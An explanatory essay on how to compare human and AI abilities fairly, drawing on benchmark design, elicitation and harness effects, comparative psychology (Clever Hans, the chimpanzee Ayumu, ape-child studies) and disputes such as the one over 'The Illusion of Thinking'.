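# Fair comparison of human and AI capabilities

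## What is being claimed when an AI is called better than a human?

Researchers compare an artificial intelligence (AI) system with people by scoring both on the same task or on two similar ones. They judge the AI against a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on a task. The best-known early comparisons were public matches. IBM's computer Deep Blue played the chess champion Garry Kasparov, and IBM's Watson played Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Most comparisons today use a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, and developers publish a new model's score next to a human score.

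Employers use comparisons between AI and humans to decide what work to give to AI, and safety researchers judge AI's dangerous abilities against the performance of human experts. Some definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) also refer to people. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires AI to at least match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

Researchers have no agreed definition of "superhuman." A scale proposed by Google DeepMind researchers in 2023, and restated in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), rates a system "competent" at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" at the 90th, "virtuoso" at the 99th, and "superhuman" only when it outperforms every human, though nobody can test every human. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way of profiling AI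 systems against people. Its top mark is the 99th percentile of a sample, because the uncertainty around a sample's maximum is hard to quantify.

Researchers in language processing have set a much lower bar for calling a system superhuman. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined benchmarks of natural-language understanding (NLU) on which systems had passed the human baseline. On SuperGLUE, a set of ten tasks, the human entry had fallen to eighth place on the leaderboard. Most of the people behind that entry were crowdworkers, who do small online jobs for a fee. A system that outscored them might be superhuman in this looser sense and still fall short of "expert" on the DeepMind scale.

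### Five things left open

People who say an AI beats humans at a task usually don't specify which humans they mean, or the interface, time, other resources, amount of practice and scoring method used in the comparison. Changing any one of these can reverse the conclusion.

The right people to test depend on what one wants to know. Burnell and colleagues want to see where an AI falls within the range of adult ability, so they propose testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) are interested in artificial superintelligence, which they informally describe as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. Neither comparison would tell a hospital whether a program reads X-rays as well as its own radiologists do. Motivation matters too. The 2,257 crowdworkers in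 one SuperGLUE reading task earned an average of $3.60 an hour, and Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay explains some of the machines' lead there, though they did not test this.

An interface is the form in which a player or agent receives information about a task and the means by which it acts. A person playing chess online sees a picture of a board and drags a piece with a mouse, while a program receives a list of squares and sends back a move. Language models also have a harness, the software that feeds the model information, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines the harness more fully, as also determining when to check the work, how to recover from a failure and when to stop. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran five models under five harnesses on 107 medical tasks. The harness, together with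 how well it suited the particular model, accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. They conclude that a score belongs to a model and its harness together, so the claim "this model beats doctors" is incomplete unless it also names the harness.

Time affects a comparison through both the total allowance and the speed of each response. Reaction delay, the time between an event becoming visible and the player's or agent's response to it, can decide a match in a fast video game. Burnell and colleagues regard speed as only partly cognitive because it depends on a system's hardware and network as well as on how it goes about a problem. Tools, computing power and repeated attempts are also resources. On the machine's side, most of these fall under elicitation, which is testers' efforts to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, harness and number of attempts. *An Approach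 to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a case in which tool use, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques raised results on a security benchmark by up to 20 times. It also acknowledges that elicitation has no clear stopping point, since some further improvement is always available. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a claim about a model's capability is really a claim about a test configuration if it omits the elicitation.

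People also need conditions that bring out their best performance, and studies often do little to provide them. The workers who supplied the human answers for the first version of SQuAD, a reading test, were paid $9 an hour and advised to finish five questions in two minutes.

Either the humans or the AI systems may get more practice before a comparison. For most SuperGLUE tasks, the crowdworkers had a short training round of 20 or 30 examples, while the systems at the top of the leaderboard had gone through specialised training. Newer studies sometimes give the humans more preparation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that human participants may get instructions, practice trials and attention checks, while the model is tested without preparation.

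A benchmark's "human" score can describe either a group or a typical individual. In SuperGLUE's test of whether one sentence follows from another, five people answered each question and the majority answer counted, so the group could correct individual mistakes. This gave a human accuracy of 93.6%. In its test of word meanings, the researchers averaged individual scores and got 80%, which describes a typical member of the group. The leaderboard labels both figures "human". The people also answered far fewer questions than the machines. On one task they saw 100, about 3% of the test set.

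Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities, developers who use a human baseline should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, how much time they had, and how their test differed from the AI's.

### Performance and competence

Even a fully described score may be a poor guide to an ability. The standard way to explain this comes from Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), which separates competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of the language in concrete situations. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan because memory is limited and attention wanders. A linguist who treated every slip as a gap in the speaker's knowledge would therefore describe the grammar incorrectly.

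Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction between competence (what a system knows) and performance (what it does) to machines, and proposed ways to match the constraints on the two sides. In one of his examples, babies drop their favourite toys with no apparent worry about gravity, yet in experiments they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, as if the floating one surprised them. The dropping may reflect only poor control of their hands, rather than ignorance of gravity.

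Testers don't need to talk about what a machine "knows", which invites an argument about minds. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. *Just aware enough* (2026) takes a related definition from Harding and Sharadin, under which a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed, under appropriate conditions, when it "tries". Much of the difficulty is in deciding which conditions are "ideal" or "appropriate". Two people can agree on every score and still disagree about an ability if, for example, one treats poor eyesight as an obstacle to showing the ability and the other treats good eyesight as part of it.

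Performance can overstate or understate competence. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a student who passes by cheating and another who knows the subject but fails from anxiety. A weak system can win through an irrelevant advantage. Firestone mentions game-playing programs that always see the complete map and respond faster than any person could, and critics raised similar doubts about AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. An able system can also fail because of an irrelevant obstacle, such as an answer format it cannot produce.

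Both errors occurred in one experiment. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compares people and AI models on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles. The solver sees a few coloured grids before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle is based on a simple idea such as "inside and outside". People, who saw the puzzles as pictures, got 73% right. OpenAI's model o3 got 77.1% right when the grids came as text, with a number standing for each colour, and 5.6% when they came as images. By accuracy alone, o3 was slightly better than people with text and far worse with images.

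Beger and colleagues also looked at the rules that models and people gave for their answers. In one puzzle, the solver has to return the colour in the middle of a row. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 got the right answer by finding the colours that occurred least often, sorting them by code number and taking the second smallest, a rule that has nothing to do with position. For o3, which could run code in both formats, accuracy overstated its grasp of the ideas when it worked from text and understated it when it worked from images. With text, about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, against about 7% of people's. With images, it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%.

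The percentages make the evidence about people look stronger than it is. The original experimenters collected no rules for the puzzles that people got wrong, and Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers. No one has given people the text version either, which might lead them to use the same shortcuts.

Millière and Rathkopf also object on principle to "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a machine lacks an ability because it succeeds by a method that humans do not use. For them, what matters is whether the method generalises. I think that is the right test, and the colour-sorting rule fails it because renumbering the colours would break the rule without moving the middle of the row. An odd rule that still worked after such changes would deserve full credit.

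### Outcomes, skills and progress

How much all this matters depends on what the comparison is for. An outcome claim is a claim that the system achieves a certain result in the world. Genewein and colleagues mention the conversion of Bun, a software project of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. A manager with a similar job has no reason to slow the machine to human typing speed before comparing it with a team of engineers, since speed is part of what the manager is paying for. If the new version works, it matters little whether the system understands the code in some deeper sense. But the test has to resemble the conditions of use. Burnell and colleagues consider trials on the actual workflow essential before deployment, even if a system does well on tests of separate abilities.

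A skill claim is that the system decides or reasons better than people do. Faster controls, a wider view of the map or a calculator can distort the result if only one side has it, so the tester has to remove any such advantage or show that it made no difference.

A progress claim is that AI has improved by a certain amount relative to people, for instance from the median to the 90th percentile in two years. Such a claim can still hold if the test is somewhat unfair, as long as the unfairness stays constant, but changing the standard of comparison is far more damaging. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a result is only as general as its set of tasks, which the party making the claim chooses and can widen or narrow afterwards.

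The choice of model can also make a comparison misleading. Gringras and Salahshoor audited thousands of papers that evaluate language models and found that the median paper tested models well behind the best available at the time. The gap was about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later Claude Opus 4.5 on an index of overall capability. Yet about half of the abstracts stated their conclusions about "AI" in general. A timeline of AI progress based on such papers would lag behind the actual progress.

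Suppose that a chess program plays 100 games against a panel of grandmasters, with one minute a side for the whole game, and wins 80 with no draws. It then plays the same panel 100 times with two hours a side and wins 20, again with no draws. The outcome claim that the program beats these grandmasters is true for one-minute chess but false for two-hour chess.

The 80 wins are weaker evidence than they seem for the skill claim, that the program judges positions better. If the grandmasters need half a second to make each move with a mouse, while the program sends its moves instantly, they spend 20 seconds on mouse movements over 40 moves. That is a third of their time in a one-minute game but less than 0.3% of it in a two-hour game. They may have lost mostly on time. One could test this by replaying the games with 20 extra seconds for the grandmasters and counting how many the program still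 wins.

The two-hour losses do not settle the question of skill either. If the program always moves after one second, it spent about 40 seconds on a game in which its opponents could think for two hours. Its designers may never have set it up to use the extra time.

A claim of progress requires a result from a second date. Suppose last year's version won 10 of 100 one-minute games against the same panel, with the same mouse. Then the program has improved a great deal at one-minute chess, and the mouse matters much less because the grandmasters lost the same 20 seconds to it both times. If last year's panel had been club players instead, the two results would not show how much the program had improved.

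## What did psychologists learn from comparing animals with humans?

Comparative psychologists, who study how different species perceive, learn and remember, were arguing about fair tests long before the first chess programs. Experimenters cannot tell an animal what a test is for. The animal may fail because it is frightened, has just eaten or cannot see the stimulus properly. It may also succeed in a way the experimenter did not anticipate, which was the problem psychologists worried about first.

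### Morgan's Canon and Clever Hans

In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan laid down a rule, later named Morgan's Canon, that an observer should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. Morgan's fox terrier, Tony, could open a gate by lifting the latch with his head, and Morgan had watched him learn to do it. Tony used to push his head between the railings to look at the road, and one day he happened to lift the latch. He then took about three weeks to go straight to the right place. A habit that began by accident was enough to explain what Tony did, though a visitor who hadn't seen him learn might have thought that he understood latches.

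Morgan clarified in a later edition that his canon allows the higher explanation where independent evidence shows that the animal has the higher faculty. Philosophers have still criticised the rule because it is unclear what makes one faculty "higher" than another, and because the lower explanation is not always the more likely one. Simon Fitzpatrick, in *Doing Away with Morgan's Canon* (2008), argued that researchers should accept whichever explanation the evidence favours, and suspend judgement if it favours none. Tony's case fits this view well, because Morgan's best reason for the lower explanation was that he had watched Tony learn.

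The field's most famous warning came from Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin. Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolmaster, had spent years teaching him, and by 1904 Hans could apparently do arithmetic, read a clock and identify the composer of a piece of music, answering by tapping a hoof. Many observers suspected a trick, but Hans could also answer when von Osten was away, and a commission that examined him that year found no deception.

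In the demonstrations, the questioner had always known the answer, so the psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans with questioners who did not. Hans tapped the number on a card correctly 98% of the time when the questioner had looked at it, but only 8% of the time when the questioner had not. In another test, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered a second, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans nearly always failed. He also failed when he could not see the questioner.

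Pfungst eventually found the cue. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and when the count reached the right number they raised their heads very slightly. Hans started tapping at the first movement and stopped at the second. The questioners didn't know they were doing this. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell adds that Hans could still read Pfungst's signals when Pfungst tried to suppress them.

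Sending the trainer away was a weaker control than it had looked, because it only ruled out signals from one man. Pfungst's controls worked because the two explanations predicted different results. A horse that could add would do equally well whether or not the questioner knew the answer, while a horse that relied on cues would do worse when the questioner didn't know it. Modern laboratories often take the questioner out of the room. *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* (Muramatsu and Matsuzawa, 2023) describes test booths where a computer chooses the stimuli, scores each touch and releases a piece of raisin or apple, so there is nobody to give a cue.

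### When an animal fails

Failures can also mislead. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*, writes that comparative psychologists have worked hard to avoid false positives, which credit an animal with an ability it lacks, but have only recently confronted false negatives, which miss an ability it has. He attributes some false negatives to "anthropofabulation", the habit of judging other creatures against an inflated idea of what humans can do.

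By 1960, however, some psychologists were working on the problem. Suppose a rat learns a task faster than a fish. The rat may be the better learner, or the fish may not have been hungry enough to try. Experimenters can't make the two equally hungry, because nobody knows how long a fish must go without food to be as hungry as a rat that has missed a day's meals. The American psychologist M. E. Bitterman proposed a method he called control by systematic variation, in which the experimenter trains separate groups of fish at many levels of hunger. If the fish learn more slowly than the rats at every level, hunger is a poor explanation for the gap. The experimenter can then vary the size of the reward or the brightness of the stimulus in the same way.

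Bitterman applied this thinking to reversal learning. An animal learns that one of two stimuli brings food. The experimenter then swaps them repeatedly, each time waiting for the animal to adjust. Rats adjust faster as the swaps go on. Bitterman's African mouthbreeders, small freshwater fish, did not, and in 1965 he presented this as a real difference between fish and rats. Later experimenters, some of them in his own laboratory, found that fish did improve under other training conditions. Systematic variation can rule out only the variables that experimenters think to vary, over the range they try.

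Because many differences had faded in this way, the British psychologist Euan Macphail proposed a null hypothesis in *Brain and Intelligence in Vertebrates* (1982) that vertebrates do not differ in intelligence at all, except for humans, because of language. He argued that when one species outscores another, researchers should first attribute the difference to contextual variables, which are features of the test situation that affect the score but are not part of the animal's intelligence. These include whether the animal can perceive the stimuli, whether its body can make the response and how much it wants the reward.

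Critics objected that such a hypothesis is almost impossible to refute. If a pigeon outperforms a goldfish, a defender of the hypothesis can suggest that the goldfish saw the display badly. If a better display makes no difference, the defender can blame the food, then the water temperature, then the shape of the tank. No experiment can rule out every explanation of this kind. Failing to show that two species differ also doesn't prove that they are the same, especially if the experiments were small.

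The objection holds against the hypothesis as a whole, but not against particular explanations of this kind. For example, it is easy to test whether the goldfish could see the display. Macphail's proposal therefore works better as a procedure than as a theory of vertebrate minds. Researchers would first identify the likely contextual variables and test them, then attribute the gap to intelligence if it remains. A sceptic who still blames the test after that should say which part of it is at fault.

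### A chimpanzee's memory for numerals

In the 2000s a chimpanzee appeared to beat people at a memory test. Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007), in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, had taught three chimpanzee mothers and their young to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in ascending order, wherever they appeared on a screen. In the "masking task" that followed, white squares covered the remaining numerals as soon as the chimpanzee touched the first one, and it had to touch the squares in the right order from memory. Ayumu, one of the young chimpanzees, did best.

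To compare the animals with humans, the researchers designed a "limited-hold" task, in which squares replace the numerals after a fixed time, no matter how quickly the player responds. Each trial showed five numerals, such as 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds. The shortest exposure leaves no time to look around the screen. Someone who touched the squares at random would get the order right once in 120 attempts.

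The players were Ayumu, his mother Ai, who was the best of the three mothers, and nine university students. The students and Ai did worse as the exposure shortened, and Ai scored below the students' average. Ayumu's accuracy hardly changed, and he was significantly better than the students at 430 and 210 milliseconds, though not at 650. At 210 milliseconds he got about 79% of trials right, while the students and Ai got between 20% and 40%. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than adult humans do. Working memory is the capacity to hold information in mind briefly while using it.

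They described the test as a comparison under "exactly identical conditions". The screen, numerals and exposure times were the same for everyone, but the players' preparation was very different. Ayumu had started learning numerals at the age of four and the masking task at about five. He then did ten sessions of 50 trials in the limited-hold task, while each student did one session. His accuracy was just as steady across the exposure times in his first limited-hold session, so practice at that exact task cannot explain much, but the masking task had already given him long training in memorising a screen of numerals quickly.

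Two studies tested the effect of practice. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (2009), Silberberg and Kearns trained two people on the limited-hold task until their accuracy matched Ayumu's. In *Do Young Chimpanzees Have Extraordinary Working Memory?* (2010), Cook and Wilson reported that two university students substantially outperformed Ayumu after practice.

Two people are enough to refute the idea that adult humans cannot do this, but far too few to show how well a typical person would do after training. Ayumu's score is similarly weak evidence about chimpanzees in general, because he was the best performer of six and his mother did worse than the students.

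A larger experiment on people gave a more mixed result. Roberts and Quillinan, in *The Chimp Challenge*, put a version of the task online as a game, and about 170 volunteers played about 16,500 trials in a month. As a group they did slightly better than the original students but clearly worse than Ayumu at 210 milliseconds. But among those who had got more than 75% of their five-numeral trials right, 66 came within 5% of his score. That figure slightly overstates how well people did, because Roberts and Quillinan picked these players for their high scores on the same kind of trial. The game was also easier than the original task, because the five-numeral trials always used 1 to 5, so a player who remembered four numerals could work out the last.

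Practice mattered in the game too. In Roberts and Quillinan's statistical model, every thousand earlier trials was associated with a rise of about 11 percentage points in the share of numerals a player got right. Some of that rise may reflect good players staying longer. The typical player stopped after 24 trials.

People succeeded in only 75 of 2,347 attempts with nine numerals at 210 milliseconds, and the best regular player managed 18%. Roberts and Quillinan concluded that chimpanzees are still better. They describe the 2007 experiment as a test with nine numerals, but the published comparison with humans used five. A later report that they cite supports their conclusion better, because in it a chimpanzee got 80% right with eight numerals at 210 milliseconds.

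Matsuzawa, in *Primate Memory* (2021), accepts that people improve with practice but writes that nobody has matched Ayumu's speed and accuracy with nine numerals in the masking task. People can usually do that task if they first study the screen for ten to twenty seconds. Ayumu may well have a real advantage here, but this claim differs from the one made in 2007 because it involves a different task, nearly twice as many numerals, and a score that combines speed with accuracy. Testing it would require training people on nine numerals for about as long as Ayumu had trained.

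Researchers also disagree about how far such results generalize. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2021) reviews experiments on several aspects of working memory and puts chimpanzees at about the level of a four- or five-year-old child. It estimates that a chimpanzee can hold two items in mind, give or take one, compared with the traditional figure of seven, give or take two, for human adults. Its senior author first inferred the estimate of two from how chimpanzees crack nuts, a very different task from recalling numerals on a screen. Ayumu's feat and the low estimate could both be right if "working memory" covers several abilities that are not closely correlated. In that case, a win on one fast visual task would show superiority only at that task.

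### Apes and children

Ayumu and the students differed mainly in how much they had practiced, but apes and children differ in almost everything about their lives. In one of the largest studies comparing them, published in *Science* in 2007, Esther Herrmann, Josep Call, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on problems about space, quantity and cause. On social problems, such as finding a reward by following someone's pointing finger or copying a demonstrated solution, the children got about 74% right and the apes about a third. The researchers took this as evidence that humans have evolved special skills for learning from one another.

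Christophe Boesch, who had studied wild chimpanzees in Ivory Coast for decades, had already criticized such comparisons in *What Makes Us Human (Homo sapiens)?* (2007). Captive apes often grow up in surroundings far poorer than a forest, yet experimenters compare them with well-cared-for Western children and treat each group as representative of its species. The test conditions also differ. A child typically sits near a parent and interacts with an adult of its own species, while an ape faces a human through bars or mesh. Boesch argued that wild chimpanzees, which hunt in groups and crack nuts with stone hammers, show abilities that laboratory tests miss.

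In *Assessing the Validity of Ape-Human Comparisons* (2008), Tomasello and Call defended the experiments. Field observers see impressive behaviour, but they usually cannot tell what produces it. Chimpanzees hunting in a group might share a plan, or each might be running to the best place still free. An experimenter can separate those possibilities by changing one thing at a time. The results also count against a general handicap. If being behind bars, feeling nervous or having a human tester were holding the apes back, they should have done badly on the physical problems too, but the chimpanzees did about as well as the children on those.

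This is a good argument against a handicap that affects all tasks alike, but a weaker one against a handicap that affects only the social tasks. A chimpanzee can largely ignore the human when working out which cup holds more food, but not when interpreting a pointing hand. A human partner would therefore be a disadvantage in just the tasks where the apes fell behind. Testing chimpanzees with a trained chimpanzee partner would help distinguish the two explanations, though it is hard to train a chimpanzee to point.

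In *The Mismeasure of Ape Social Cognition*, David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins argued that researchers usually compare two groups that differ in species, rearing, preparation for the test and test procedure, and then attribute the result to species. In an earlier commentary they had called laboratory and zoo chimpanzees "BIZARRE", for barren, institutional, zoo and other rare rearing environments. Heidi Lyn, Jamie Russell and Hopkins provided some direct evidence for the argument in 2010, when they found that apes raised in close, language-rich contact with people understood pointing much better than apes with a standard captive upbringing. The species was the same, so the gap must have come from the animals' histories.

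Barriers raise a similar doubt about the claim that dogs follow human pointing better than apes do. Hannah Clark, Mahmoud Elsherif and Leavens reviewed the published experiments in 2019 and found that nearly all the primates had been tested behind a barrier, while hardly any of the dogs had. A barrier is sensible with adult chimpanzees, which can badly injure a person, but it means those studies cannot separate the effect of being an ape from the effect of being behind a barrier.

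Defenders of a species difference can accept all this, because species may still differ in how easily a skill develops. Most human children learn to follow a pointing finger without anyone making a special effort, while apes seem to need an unusual upbringing to do it well. But critics have the stronger argument that an untrained captive ape's low score doesn't show that apes lack the ability, because apes raised differently have shown it.

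### Principles for babies, animals and machines

In an essay based on her 2025 lecture at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Mitchell draws six principles from this kind of work. The first is that researchers should be aware of their tendency to see human traits in other things. A monkey's bared-teeth "smile", for example, signals terror. The second, which she considers perhaps the most important, is that researchers should distrust hypotheses, including their own, and design controls for other ways the subject could have produced the behaviour.

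Mitchell's main example besides Clever Hans is a dispute over babies. In 2007 researchers showed infants a wooden circle with eyes that seemed to be trying to climb a hill. One shape pushed it up and another pushed it down. Nearly all the infants then reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that babies prefer those who behave well towards others. A second group noticed in 2012 that the circle bounced when it reached the top, which happened only in the scenes with the helper. In their own tests, infants preferred the hinderer when the circle bounced only in the hinderer's scenes, and split evenly when it bounced in both. The first team replied in 2015 that the new scenes might have hidden the climber's goal from the infants. In 2024 a repeat of the original study in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell regrets that this sort of exchange is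 rare in AI research.

The remaining principles are about what to do with a score. Researchers should vary the test items to see whether success carries over. Mitchell and Martha Lewis did this with puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" When they shuffled the order of the alphabet, people did about as well as before, while the GPT models of the time did substantially worse. Researchers should also examine how the subject gets its answers, and should separate performance from competence. For example, babies under about nine months did not search for a hidden toy, and Jean Piaget took this to mean that they did not know it still existed. Many later psychologists suspect that the babies knew but could not yet plan the search. The last principle is to study errors and take negative results seriously.

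The list doesn't require the two sides to take the same test in the same way. Ayumu's experiment was meant to compare how much a chimpanzee and a human can remember from a glance, so the exposure time has to be the same for both, such as 210 milliseconds. But the amount of practice can differ. If both sides got only the same 500 trials, the chimpanzee would do badly, because it would still be learning the order of the numerals, which the students have known since childhood. It would be fairer to teach the chimpanzee the numerals first and then let each player practise the memory task until the scores stopped rising, even if one took a week and the other a year. The rewards should differ too, since a small piece of raisin may keep a chimpanzee working for 50 trials, but a student might try harder for money.

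Nobody can be sure that the raisin motivates the chimpanzee as much as the money motivates the students. Bitterman had the same problem with the hungry fish, and his solution would work here too. Researchers could vary the students' payment and the chimpanzee's food, and see whether the order of the scores ever changes.

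## When does a model's failure say little about its ability?

Language models can fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. An auxiliary demand is anything a test requires besides that ability, such as understanding the instructions or writing a very long answer. The idea comes from research on children, who may know an answer but misunderstand the question. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) distinguishes such demands from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, but it still measures arithmetic. Rewriting the same sums as word problems adds reading as an auxiliary demand.

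### Biases against machines

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model's failure always shows that it lacks the ability. The assumption is wrong because a model can also fail due to auxiliary demands or too little computation during the test. They describe an experimental model that could repeat an internal processing step as often as the testers allowed. It had to fill a gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", and after more it favoured the right answer, "glow sticks". Two processes in one network can also interfere with each other. A network that has learned a general method of addition may still give wrong answers because it also memorised examples during training.

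Their other bias, mechanistic chauvinism, concerns a machine's successes. Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" describes two errors about the human side of the comparison. People define an ability by the way humans show it, and they overestimate how well humans do because they rely on introspection and tradition.

In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, Buckner addresses the complaint that neural networks need far more data than people. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, learned from more than 160,000 human games and then played over 100 million against itself. Its opponent Lee Sedol could not have played more than 50,000. Buckner accepts such figures but objects to how critics count human experience. They might count an infant's ten minutes with a new toy as one example. But human vision takes in about 10 to 12 images a second, or at least 6,000 in ten minutes, and the brain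 replays experiences during sleep. Buckner estimates that the infant gets tens of thousands of examples.

Counting this way narrows the gap but probably doesn't close it. Successive views of one toy are nearly identical, so a learner gets less from them than from the same number of different toys. AlphaGo also played about 2,000 times as many games as Lee. Buckner's argument is more convincing for people who learn a new handwritten character from a single example, because they have had years of practice with other characters.

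A sceptic may worry that such arguments can excuse any failure. A defender could blame the instructions, then the answer format, then the amount of computation, much as Macphail's followers could always blame another contextual variable. Millière and Rathkopf limit such excuses by requiring that the supposed obstacle actually lower the score and that it be separate from the ability the test is meant to measure.

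The second condition can be hard to settle. When Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet in their letter puzzles, the models' scores fell. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in an unfamiliar sequence, which the models of the time did badly unless they could run code. One can test whether counting caused the drop by letting the model run code and seeing if its score recovers. But someone who thinks a good reasoner should be able to apply a familiar relation in an unfamiliar order may regard the counting as part of the ability. Anyone defending the model should at least have to name the obstacle and test the model without it. Until they do, the failure still counts against the model, but only a little if the obstacle is plausible.

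### Two experiments on language

In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues compared people with language models on sentences nested inside other sentences, such as "The dogs that the boy near the trees feeds are asleep". Here "feeds" has to agree with "boy", and "are" with "dogs", although other nouns are closer to the verbs. People did better than the models on the hard cases. But Millière and Rathkopf note that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen no examples.

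In 2023, Andrew Lampinen repeated the models' side of the experiment with a few examples in the prompt. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced. The examples may have taught the models the pattern, just as the training could have taught it to people. To compare the two without preparation, a tester would have to use people's first attempts. Lampinen reanalysed the human data and found that on the hardest sentences those attempts may have been no better than chance.

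Hu and Frank asked whether auxiliary demands hurt weaker models more, as they hurt younger children more. One of their tests used pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs", including 650 pairs from a standard collection. A language model assigns a probability to any string of words, so in the less demanding version they checked which sentence had the higher probability. In the more demanding version, they asked the model which sentence was more grammatical and told it to answer 1 or 2.

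They also compared choosing an answer with producing one. In one problem, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. The less demanding version compared the probabilities the model assigned to these two answers, while the other required the model to write its own. Two further tests covered number patterns and predicting the last word of a passage.

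Models scored lower on the more demanding versions for all four abilities, and the gap was widest for models with fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) or less training. A large model may therefore beat a small one on a benchmark partly because it copes better with the way the test asks its questions. Claims of progress face the same problem, since a rising score can reflect better test-taking as well as greater ability.

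Later work shows that comparing probabilities can also understate a model's ability. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested whether models understand emphasis. If Mary gave one book to her teacher and another to a friend, "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true, but "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. He used 282 pairs of sentences, eight ways of marking emphasis and 17 models with between 0.6 and 35 billion parameters. Small models did better when he compared probabilities, but the larger models in Google's Gemma 4 family did far better when he asked them to choose.

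His explanation is that models rarely emphasise words without a reason in the preceding text, so the capitals or italics make both sentences improbable and harder to compare. When he replaced the usual marks with random symbols, the scores based on probabilities fell proportionally more than those based on choosing. So a method that is undemanding for a small model with ordinary sentences can be the more demanding one for a larger model with unusual sentences.

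### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a much-discussed paper published by Apple researchers in June 2025, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made any size. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. The best known of the puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the others back on top. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n discs take 2^n − 1 moves.

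The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 answers per model for each size of puzzle, and counted any answer with a wrong move as a failure. Claude was nearly perfect with five discs, but the models began to collapse at seven or eight. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the puzzles with eight discs and collapsed at nine. Beyond a certain size, the models also wrote less working, although they had room for more. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might face fundamental barriers to general reasoning. The Guardian published an article by the psychologist Gary Marcus headlined "When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do".

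The best-known reply was Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which the AI model Claude Opus largely wrote. It argued that the failures came mostly from the design of the experiment. Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could write at most 64,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Lawsen estimates that each move takes about ten tokens, which gives these lengths for the full list of moves:

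| Discs | Moves | Tokens needed | Share of the 64,000 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

No model could have written out the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 discs within its output limit, so failing there is not evidence about its ability to reason. But the list of moves for eight discs takes up only a twenty-fifth of that limit. Lawsen first assumed that models rewrite the whole list at every step, which would have put the limit at six or seven discs, close to where accuracy collapsed. After readers pointed out that models don't do this, Lawsen accepted in a corrected version that most collapses came well before the limit.

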